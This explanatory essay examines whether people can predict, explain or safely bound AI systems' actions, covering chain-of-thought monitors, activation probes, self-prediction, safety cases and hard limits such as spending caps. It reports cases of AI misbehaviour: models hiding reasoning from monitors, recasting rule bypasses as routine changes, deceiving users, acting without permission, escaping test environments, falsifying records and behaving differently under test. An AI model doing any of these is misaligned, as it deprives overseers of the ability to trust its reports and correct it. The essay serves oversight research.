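Schut and colleagues made puzzles from the surviving concepts. Each puzzle is a position in which AlphaZero's solution uses one of the concepts. In one, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This is slow and gives Black time to improve, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers say such a concept is hard to put into words without oversimplifying it, so they taught by example. After the grandmasters had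 tried to solve puzzles and studied AlphaZero's moves, they were better at finding the moves it would choose. Their comments also suggested that they understood its plans.

Since the task was to find AlphaZero's move, players who improved at it also got better at predicting AlphaZero. The result is therefore rare evidence that teaching can narrow a gap in skill enough to improve predictions. But the evidence is limited, because only four players took part and their improvement between the first and second attempts could also have come from practice with the format or from easier puzzles. Separating these effects from learning would require comparing the players with equally strong ones who solved the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, says that the results "show" an improvement, while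 the more cautious journal version says that they "suggest" one.

The results also depend on which concepts were selected. Step 4 removed everything that the other AI system couldn't learn, so the study shows that some of AlphaZero's knowledge can be taught, but not how much. Schut and colleagues also set aside strength that comes purely from computing power, which examples can't pass on to a person. They chose grandmasters partly because these ideas might be just within their reach, and a club player might have learned nothing from the same puzzles. The grandmasters improved on positions selected to illustrate particular ideas, not on AlphaZero's moves in general.

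### Explaining a run of many steps

AlphaZero's retreat to c1 makes sense only as the start of a plan, and the same is true of much of what an agent does. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual explanation methods don't suit agents, because these methods identify which parts of an input influenced one output. Someone investigating an agent wants to know why it chose a particular tool at a particular point, why it dropped its plan, or why it failed to recover from an error. The answers depend on what the agent had already done and seen.

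They tested an alternative on 50 runs of a simulated airline service desk. A language model read the log of each run and looked for six kinds of fault, without being told whether the run had succeeded. The clearest warning sign was an agent losing track of the situation, for example by working from out-of-date information about a booking. This happened in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 74% of runs without it. Another fault, using a tool incorrectly, was more common in successful runs. With only 50 runs and six kinds of fault to compare, one fault might stand out by luck. The paper also reports 28 successful runs in one place, while its percentages imply 31.

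The explanations diagnose finished runs, so they aren't forecasts. An observer who noticed halfway through a run that the agent had lost track of a booking would have reason to expect failure, but she still wouldn't know which command the agent would issue next.

None of the language-model experiments described here tests whether an explanation of one decision helps people predict the decisions that follow. The benefit would probably fade. If an agent explains that it opened the error log because a test had failed, readers still can't infer what it will do if the log is empty. Even with a new explanation at every step, long sequences would be hard to predict. If explanations raised the accuracy of each prediction from 75% to 83%, and errors at different steps were independent, the chance of predicting ten steps in a row would rise from about 6% to 16%.

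An explanation of the plan should stay useful for longer. Someone who understands that AlphaZero is moving its pieces to the queenside can anticipate the general direction of several moves, though not their order. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* makes a similar point about written text. An explanation usually can't identify the exact summary a model will write, but it can narrow the possibilities to, say, summaries that mention the opening ceremony.

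### Is prediction the test of an explanation?

Mayne and colleagues base their measure on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in related cases. For example, if a lender tells an applicant that it rejected her because of her low income, she will expect a different result with a higher income. If a higher income wouldn't change the result, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. An explanation that has no implications for any other case can't be tested this way, so there is little reason to believe it.

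But a true explanation can fail to improve an observer's predictions. She may have guessed correctly without it, as Hong and Roth's volunteers often did when the follow-up question was almost the same as the original. She may be unable to do the calculation, as with the chess engine, or the action may depend on chance, as with the program that tosses a coin.

An explanation that improves predictions isn't necessarily true. Explanations written by unrelated models improved predictions nearly as much as a model's own, although those models had no access to how it reached its answer. Hong and Roth warn that an explanation can improve predictions and still be a persuasive story made up afterwards.

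Other researchers start from what people do with explanations. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined situations, such as using an AI system's advice on a patient's drug dose. The interviews produced a list of 60 things the doctors and teachers might do with the information, including calling a pharmacist, talking to another teacher, asking the system for more details and trusting it more. A doctor who wants to know whether the system considered a drug interaction is checking one recommendation before acting on it, and she doesn't need to predict what the system will recommend for the next patient. The interviews show that people want explanations for many purposes, but not that explanations would lead to better decisions.

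Several of these purposes still involve predicting something other than the system's next action. An engineer who blames an agent's failures on losing track of bookings is predicting that fixing its record-keeping will make the failures rarer. She can test this by making the fix, just as the investigator tested its explanation of Gemma 3's error by renaming two inputs.

The view that explanations should be judged by how well they help people predict is hardest to defend when someone contests a decision. A rejected loan applicant who learns that the program used her postcode can object that lenders shouldn't use postcodes, even if she couldn't predict the result for anyone else. Her objection depends on which reasons are acceptable, and measuring predictive accuracy can't settle that. But she does need to be right that the postcode affected the decision, and the simplest way to check is to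 submit the same application with a different postcode.

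## Reading a plan before it is carried out

At a computer chess match, even spectators who aren't good at chess often know an engine's next move before it plays, because a screen shows the line it currently ranks best. The argument from skill doesn't rule this out, since it applies only to observers who work unaided. An observer of an AI system might read its next action in the text it writes beforehand, in the activity of its neural network, or in its own forecast of what it will do. How much this helps depends on how early the warning comes, how many actions it covers and how often it is wrong.

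### Plans that a model has to write down

A language-model agent usually writes a chain of thought before it acts. A monitor, normally a second language model, can read this text and flag anything suspicious, so the developer can block the action or ask a person to review it. The lead time is the gap between the agent stating its plan and carrying it out, which may be a few seconds, or many steps if the agent sets out a long plan at the start.

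*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks on which a model needs to think out loud from tasks on which it only tends to. The need comes from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Each time the model produces a token, information passes upwards through a fixed stack of layers. Information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through a token that the model writes and then reads. Suppose a network has 60 layers, each of which can do one step of a calculation. If the calculation has 200 steps, each depending on the one before, it takes four passes, so the model has to write down at least three intermediate results.

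A long, intricate plan therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, but a simple decision, such as deleting a file, doesn't. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst harms would require difficult reasoning, though they leave the question open. They also point out that the written reasoning may look harmless while other relevant reasoning stays inside the network. People can usually understand the text because models learn from human writing and tend to use words in the ordinary way, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

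Experiments with hints support the distinction. In *LLM CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires…*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the models often followed a simple hint about the answer without mentioning it. When the hint was complex, they gave the hinted answer hardly more often than they would have without it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that the chain of thought might contain enough information for monitoring in practice, even if it doesn't include everything that influenced the model. METR recommends thinking of the chain as a scratchpad for work that needs memory or planning, rather than as the model's account of its own reasoning. Agents are sometimes very frank in this scratchpad, as when they wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task.

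### Influences that stay out of the text

A model that needs to write out its reasoning may still leave out things that affect its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid disease, choosing between ten conditions from 22 facts about each patient. They counted the chain of thought as necessary if the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1% when it had to answer without reasoning first.

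To find out whether a fact mattered, they deleted the sentence that stated it and compared the results over many chains:

share of correct answers that depended on the fact ≥ (success rate with it − success rate without it) / success rate with it

If, for example, the model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, at least a fifth of its correct answers depended on that fact. In the actual measurements, at least 19% of correct answers depended on the patient's sex and 24% on a note about the hormone thyroxine. The model almost never wrote that it had used either.

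Bürger and colleagues tested whether these facts affected only the final answer by inserting each fact at the point where the model had settled on a diagnosis, leaving the earlier text unchanged. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine note. Most of the influence had therefore passed through the written reasoning without being given as a reason.

This failure is fairly mild for someone who only wants to know the next action, because a reader of the chain can still see which diagnosis is coming. But she can't tell that the model might have reached a different diagnosis if the patient had been a man, so she will mispredict some of its diagnoses for other patients. Bürger and colleagues expect chains to become reliable when a model must spend many consecutive steps on the thing the monitor is looking for. That is still a hypothesis, and their tests covered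 only harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters.

### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability is a monitor's ability to predict some property of what a model does, such as whether it cheats. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the usual score:

g-mean² = share of target cases caught × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

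The score doesn't depend on how rare harmful actions are, but the number of false alarms for each one caught does. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor with a score of 0.72 raises about 1,250 false alarms for each harmful action it catches. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that real monitors were systematically over-sensitive and frequently flagged harmless reasoning. Korbak and colleagues note that a high rate of false alarms can be acceptable where having the model try again takes few resources.

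OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI adds that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to do so, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in the company's alignment tests.

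The drop also appeared in tests where nobody had asked the model to hide anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors that read only the chain scored lower for Astra than for Sol at most chain lengths. OpenAI attributes this mainly to Astra writing shorter chains, including more that were empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed for longer chains but persisted in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions, where Astra's chain gave a seemingly independent reason for an answer that the testers had influenced.

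Monitors given only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. This was partly a real improvement, because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them, but it also came partly from a test in which Astra was worse at hiding a forbidden act. Such a monitor gives no advance warning unless the developer holds back each action until the monitor has checked it.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides monitorability into legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (how much of the relevant reasoning the text contains). The problem with Astra's short chains is mostly poor coverage. Korbak and colleagues had predicted a problem of this sort, since a model that can do more reasoning internally has less need to write it out.

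Changes in design could make models' reasoning harder to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before writing a token. The experts it quotes feared that other companies would extend the technique until models' reasoning steps became completely opaque. They did not claim that looping had necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor.

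### Decoding a plan in Sokoban

If a system doesn't write its plan down, an observer can look for it in the network's activations. The clearest demonstration uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error and had no built-in planning procedure. They read its plans in three steps:

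1. They recorded 3,000 puzzles and labelled every square at every move with what happened there later. One label gave the direction in which the network next pushed a box off the square, or "never". Another gave the direction from which the player next stepped onto it.
2. They took the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for each square, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from them. A linear probe is just a set of weighted sums, so it can't do much planning of its own.
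3. They tested the probe on 1,000 new puzzles and compared it with a similar probe that saw the board instead of the activations.

The results for the network's middle layer, across the four directions, were:

| Future event | Share of events the probe found | Share of its predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| A box leaves this square in a given direction | 91–93% | 91–93% |
| The player enters this square from a given direction | 81–84% | 81–82% |

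So 7–9% of the predicted pushes were false alarms. A probe given the board, including the neighbouring squares, found only about a third of the pushes. These figures are for single squares, and the chance of decoding a whole plan without a mistake is lower.

The labels cover the rest of the puzzle, and puzzles in the test set average about 26 moves, so the warning can come long before the push. But early plans are less dependable. In one case the decoded plan first had a box going down a corridor where it would have blocked the player's way to another box, and then changed to a longer route. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five moves before starting, the decoded plans became more accurate, so an observer who waits gets a better forecast but has less time to use it.

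The order of events is also hard to predict from the plan. Bush and colleagues trained other probes to predict the exact action between one and ten moves ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes that took the board as input. The network might plan routes for several boxes at once, and the decoded plan usually doesn't show which route comes next. An observer who has a copy of the network can run it to predict the immediate action. Decoding would be more useful where she can't simulate the surroundings.

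A probe might pick up information that the network contains but doesn't use. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues edited the plan. They designed levels with a short and a long route, and the network normally took the short one. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route.

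Edits concerning the player's path made the network switch to the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer, and edits concerning a box did so in 56–81%. Edits of similar size with random weights succeeded in 28–34% of cases for the player and 4–32% for a box. The decoded plan therefore affects what the network does, though control over the boxes was far from complete.

### Chess moves and rhymes

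Researchers have found similar signs of planning in the chess engine Leela. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, trained a probe on the activations of Leela's network. In positions where Leela found a single best line, the probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. This result may not extend to the many chess positions that have several good moves.

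Language models also choose some words before they write them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, its activations represented "rabbit", and the model then ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

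This was a case study, so it doesn't show how many plans a monitor would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. The researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ready-made tools for reading activations also didn't improve predictions in the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues.

Sokoban plans are easier to read than a software agent's because every one consists of steps and pushes, so the researchers knew which labels to use. Nobody has a complete list of what a software agent might plan. A probe for "about to delete files" may work well and still miss an agent that is about to ask someone else to delete them.

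### Asking a system what it will do

Asking the system what it will do would be simpler. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can predict their own answers better than another model can. They typically described a prompt to the model, such as a list of animals to continue, and asked for the second letter of the answer it would give. The model had to reply without writing any reasoning.

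Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour no better, or barely better, than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained Llama 70B on facts about its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new kinds of task, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Extra training data hardly helped GPT-4o predict Llama, so Llama seems to have had some information about itself that its recorded behaviour didn't provide.

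Despite this advantage, the trained models were still wrong about half the time on very short answers. They did no better than guessing the most common result when predicting features of a longer text, such as the name of a story's main character or the tone of a film review. The advantage also disappeared when the models had to predict whether a hint or a challenge like "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o 76.5%.

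Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may predict a property of its answer by working out the answer internally and then reading off the property. It could work out a single word in one pass through its layers, but not a film review. If this is correct, the model's forecasts of its own behavior, made without written reasoning, will tend to fail on the same long tasks that require it to write its plan in the chain of thought.

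Later studies found less self-knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction and found no sign of privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues also found none.

On longer tasks, the available tests mostly cover forecasts of whether the agent will succeed, not of the steps it will take. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most could distinguish easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a task with many steps. The better-calibrated ratings in the study by Rabanser and colleagues came after each task, so they were not predictions.

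Even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't tell an agent which messages will arrive tomorrow or how its own random draws will turn out.

### Knowing the next step but not where it leads

If a chess engine displays that it is about to give up its queen, a spectator knows the move in advance but may not know whether it wins the game. To find out, she would need to see the rest of the planned line and understand it.

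A monitor can also miss a harmful action even when the chain of thought contains enough information to reveal it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) distinguishes an ideal monitor, which makes the best possible use of the chain of thought, from practical monitors with limited abilities. A more capable monitor could catch more, but people would then have to trust a system whose judgments they can't easily check.

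A plan's wording can mislead a reader even when it reveals the action. In coding tasks that had no honest solution, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a rule. OpenAI does not think Astra's wording necessarily shows deliberate concealment. Someone reading Astra's chain of thought could predict exactly what code it would write and still approve it if they had forgotten the rule.

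Missing context also causes false alarms. In the same coding tasks, the monitor flagged some of Sol's honest runs as suspicious because their chains included temporary hacks that Sol later undid. In other tests, a monitor given only the chain had no evidence that the user had approved an action elsewhere in the conversation.

Unfamiliar plans are especially hard to assess. Some tests ask a monitor to identify the steps a model took, then check the monitor's answer against a list of valid solutions. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open…*, another LessWrong post, notes that these tests produce errors when a model finds a valid solution that isn't on the list. A human reviewer who compares plans with the methods she knows has the same difficulty.

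In Sokoban, an observer can check a decoded plan by tracing it on the grid, because the rules are simple and nothing outside the grid matters. Suppose instead that a software agent writes that it will empty a temporary folder to free up space. The observer knows the next command and sees no harm in it, but the folder contains the only copy of a colleague's work. If the agent doesn't know this either, the danger won't appear in its chain of thought, its activations or its forecast, and the observer would have to look in the folder to find it.

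## Judging a system safe without a list of its actions

An administrator who has no time to look in the temporary folder can still protect her colleague's work. She can set up the computer so that files the agent deletes go to a recycle bin that it can't empty, where they stay for 30 days. Because people can recover any of these files during that time, she doesn't have to predict a deletion, explain it or read the agent's plan.

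Whether people need to predict an AI system's actions depends on the job they are doing. Of five common jobs in oversight and safety assessment, only one needs the exact action. (A guarantee in this table is a statement that holds whatever the system does, like the one about the recycle bin.)

| Task | Exact action | Kind or frequency of actions | Explanation | Guarantee over all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
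| Approving a single step | Needed, just before it happens | Not needed | Needed for the step's effects | Not needed |
| Deciding on release after tests | Not needed | Needed | Useful if real use will differ from the tests | Useful |
| Making a safety case | Not needed | Needed where no guarantee exists | Needed for why the safeguards work | Useful, but rarely covers every harm |
| Investigating an incident | Not needed | Needed to check a fix | Needed | Not needed |
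| Approving a design | Not needed | Needed for risks outside the limits | Needed for the limits, not for each decision | Needed |

### Approving a step or a release

When an agent has to ask permission before each step, the reviewer learns the exact action from the request, so she doesn't have to predict it. She still has to work out what the action will do. Software can handle some of this review. After Claude models broke into real organisations during tests, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. The classifier only has to recognise a kind of action when one appears, which is easier than predicting which agent will try to escape and how.

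Checking one step at a time can miss harm that comes from a combination of steps. An agent might copy a customer list into a shared folder to tidy it up, and an hour later give a contractor access to that folder so he can fix something else. A reviewer could reasonably approve each step, but together they give the contractor access to the customer list. Small error rates also add up. If a reviewer catches 95% of harmful steps and the agent attempts ten, she has about a 40% chance of letting at least one through. Reviewing 1,000 steps at a minute each would also take her about 17 hours.

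A decision to release a model covers millions of future actions, so developers need to know how often it will do certain kinds of thing. OpenAI didn't need to predict specific lies to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after tests showed that the model deceived users about its own actions more than its predecessor did. The model also continued with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

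The rates that developers measure in tests may not hold after release. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reviews testing methods and concludes that benchmarks often fail to predict how a model behaves in use or to find the upper limit of its abilities. The blogger nostalgebraist adds that if developers run the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training, and adjust the training until most tests pass, then whatever they release will pass, which makes the pass much weaker evidence. Suppose a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing at any one snapshot. If the snapshots were independent, a developer who tried 20 of them would have an 88% chance of finding at least one that passed. A separate set of tests helps only as long as nobody uses its results to guide training.

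### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced AI should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A system is safe enough if it poses no unacceptable risk, so a safety case doesn't have to show that harm is impossible.

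AISI's definition of a safety case requires the argument to be comprehensible. This is less demanding than requiring a comprehensible account of the system's decisions, because people can follow an argument that a locked room is secure without understanding what happens inside it. Anthropic, which adopts AISI's definition, thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. It would like a safety case to conclude with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

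An invented example shows how forecasts and safeguards can combine to give such a limit. Suppose a disaster requires a model to attempt sabotage, a monitor to miss the attempt and a sandbox to fail. Then

P(disaster) = P(attempt) × P(monitor misses it) × P(sandbox fails)

where each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. If the three are 1%, 10% and 10%, the risk is 1 in 10,000. Only the 1% is a forecast of what the model will choose to do. A developer who doesn't trust that forecast can assume that the model will certainly attempt sabotage, which raises the estimate to 1 in 100. To get back to 1 in 10,000, the safeguards would have to be 100 times as reliable.

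The other two figures may be too low. If the flaw that lets the model past the monitor also lets it out of the sandbox, the last probability is 100% instead of 10%, and the original estimate rises to 1 in 1,000. A capable model that can tell when the monitor isn't working could wait for that moment, so the 10% that testers measured on ordinary attempts may be far too low.

### After an incident

Investigators already know which action occurred and need to know why. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, says an aviation inquiry aims to find out what happened and prevent a recurrence, rather than assign blame. Preventing a recurrence involves prediction, since investigators who attribute an incident to a faulty prompt expect that correcting the prompt will make the incident rarer.

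Inquiries depend on records, and METR found that some agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified theirs. OpenAI now recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, for example in accounts that allow data to be written only once, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. thezvi would also count failed attempts as incidents, whether something stopped the model or it gave up. If one attempt in 50 succeeds, investigators who count only successes discard 98% of the evidence about what leads models to try.

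### Two ways to be wrongly reassured

Suppose a company has an AI agent buy its office supplies. The developers correctly explain that the agent buys from the lowest-priced seller with at least four stars. A manager who understands this may feel sure that the company won't overpay. Then a seller lists printer toner at 1p with £400 postage, and the agent buys it, because it compares prices before postage. The explanation implied that the agent would do this, but nobody had applied it to a listing of that kind. A clear explanation of how a system works gives assurance only about the situations that people think to work through or can prove something about.

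The opposite mistake is to treat a long record of consistent behaviour as proof that we understand the agent. If the agent has made 5,000 sensible purchases from a catalogue with free postage, its record looks excellent but contains no information about the toner. Bellot and colleagues' medical AI was unpredictable for a similar reason once a second drug fixed the patients' blood pressure.

A system can behave differently because it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. Anthropic also warned that the models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. OpenAI says that such awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests.

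Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden tendency to sabotage its work, and that a test exposes half of the models with this tendency. If the model passes, the chance falls to 11%. But if models with the tendency always recognise the test and behave well, the chance stays at 20% no matter how many times the model passes.

### An agent with £500 to spend

The company could try to approve each purchase, which means deciding whether "buying this toner for £40 is safe". That requires facts about the toner, the seller and the postage. Alternatively, it could give the agent a prepaid account with £500 and no other way to pay. The payment system follows a short rule in which B is the balance and *a* is the full amount of a payment, including postage:

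allow the payment only if 0 < a ≤ B, then replace B with B − a

At the start, the agent has spent nothing and B is £500. Each payment raises the total spent by *a* and lowers B by the same amount, so the two always add up to £500. Since the rule keeps B from falling below zero, the agent can't spend more than £500, whatever it buys and in whatever order.

This guarantee covers the agent's possible actions without anyone having to list them. An agent that can choose from 1,000 products has 10³⁰ possible sequences of ten purchases. A limit on each purchase would not give the same guarantee, because an agent allowed to spend up to £50 at a time could spend £10,000 over 200 purchases.

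Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian on the theoretical limits to verifying what code will do without running it. Those limits would matter if the company had to prove something about the agent, but it only has to check a few lines of the payment system. That check gives the same result for any agent, including a superintelligent one.

But the proof relies on assumptions about the world outside those lines. If the agent sends two £300 payments at once, and the system checks both against a £500 balance before updating it, the agent spends £600. If the agent can also send email, it might order £5,000 of furniture on credit. The company could fix the first problem by processing payments one at a time and the second by telling suppliers that the agent can't sign contracts.

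A more skilled agent can't get around the arithmetic, but it is better at finding ways to get what it needs that the designers overlooked. OpenAI's sandbox had such a gap in the service that supplied agents with software packages.

The guarantee also covers only overspending. An agent that keeps to its budget may still buy something dangerous for £30, reveal a trade secret to a seller or delete the accounts. Designers can add limits for each of these, though some harms are much harder to define than overspending. Stricter limits also make the agent less useful. A cap of £0 would rule out overspending, but the agent could not buy the paper the office needs.

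### Approving an agent that builds another agent

Suppose the agent can create helpers and give them money. The company adds a rule that any money given to a helper comes out of the agent's balance, and that the same payment system controls the helper's account. Helpers can create further helpers on the same terms. The total spent plus all the balances is still £500, so the limit holds for any number of generations, even though nobody knows what the later agents will be like or what they will buy.

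In a harder version of this problem, which Arbital calls Vingean reflection, an agent must judge a successor's design without an outside system to keep the successor in check. If the successor is more capable, Vinge's principle implies that the agent must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will see, think or do. The agent can therefore reason about these details only through general statements, such as "for every action the successor takes, that action will be safe". In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff hoped that people could choose among the possible consequences of running a smarter agent by choosing among designs in this way.

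Some researchers have modelled agents that act only after proving that an action is safe. Suppose one of these agents, the parent, is to build a successor that uses the same proof system. The successor will act only on proofs, so the parent must first prove that whatever the system proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out because such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove.

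The parent could get around the theorem by checking the proof for each action separately, but that would require knowing the successor's actions in advance. It could also build a successor with a weaker proof system, which the parent's stronger system can show to be reliable. That successor would need to give its own successor an even weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around this problem, but each had drawbacks.

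Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed this work in 2015. They noted that the usual theory of rational choice fits the problem poorly because it has an agent weigh every possible course of events in detail, including everything its successor might do. Relying on proofs avoids this, but they thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. How to extend the approach to agents that are only fairly confident in their conclusions remained unsolved.

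### What AI companies rely on

AI companies' published safety arguments mostly don't forecast particular actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, saying that each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

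Its guidelines combine forecasts with limits. The Indian Express reports that under them, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which this recognition blocks progress. This is meant to protect forecasts from one of the errors described above. Developers should also keep automated graders from seeing a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitors that read it. The guidelines cover only training, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

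OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If no agent can reach the internet, nobody has to predict which website an agent would attack. But part of the evidence that no agent can reach it is that these models tried and failed, and a later model may find a route they missed.

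Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight main claims, mostly worded as likelihoods or expected harm. OpenAI has also agreed to let outside groups assess some of its safety claims, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. These are some of the claims, sorted by the kind of support they need:

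| Claim | Whose safety argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Anthropic | Forecast of a kind of behaviour |
| Catastrophic harm from known misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Anthropic | Safeguards working when models misbehave |
| Training did not encourage subversion | OpenAI | Explanation of how training shaped the model |
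| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | OpenAI | Record of past behaviour |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | OpenAI | Monitors working on plans nobody has seen yet |

Anthropic's claim about unknown misalignment draws on its experience with earlier models, its training methods and its tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models' tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A sudden change would make earlier models a poor guide, while undetected test recognition would weaken the tests of both old and new models. These lines of evidence could fail together, so having several adds less assurance than it seems to.

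Anthropic's risk report covers events up to 15 July, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Ten days later, agents in AISI's exercise, most of them running on Mythos 5, began acting against real targets. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that METR has questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk reporting but agrees that the risk is low.

A safety argument's failure must also have consequences. In the same post, thezvi relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. As of 2025, Google DeepMind's framework has internal safety councils review a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Such thresholds concern what a model can do, which is easier to test than what it will choose to do.

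Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for a law that would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and would let regulators block them, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they are willing to hold it back. Developers can hold a model back without knowing what it would have done.

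On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI surpasses human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggests including perplexity among the common benchmarks. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of a model's average prediction loss in bits per token, so a model that averages 3 bits has a perplexity of 8. It measures how well the model predicts text, so a model with low perplexity can still be very hard for people to predict.

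### Does safety require exact prediction?

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", though he thinks people can still make AI safer because they can predict some things about it. He also quotes a writer who doubts that anyone can put specific controls on everything a bot does.

The conclusion doesn't follow from unpredictability alone. An observer can be sure that a perfect tic-tac-toe player won't lose, even without knowing which square it will take first. Controls also don't have to be specific to each activity, as the spending cap shows. Complete safety is impossible because nobody can list every harm or be certain of every assumption behind a limit. This would be true even if everyone could predict the system's next action, because they might still be wrong about its effects.

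Engineers can also reply that they routinely certify things without predicting their exact states. Nobody knows where any molecule in a gas cylinder will go next. But with 10²⁴ molecules, random variation changes the pressure by only about one part in a trillion, so an engineer can specify a wall thick enough to withstand the pressure. Yampolskiy himself compares predicting an intelligent system's overall behaviour to predicting a physical process without tracking its atoms.

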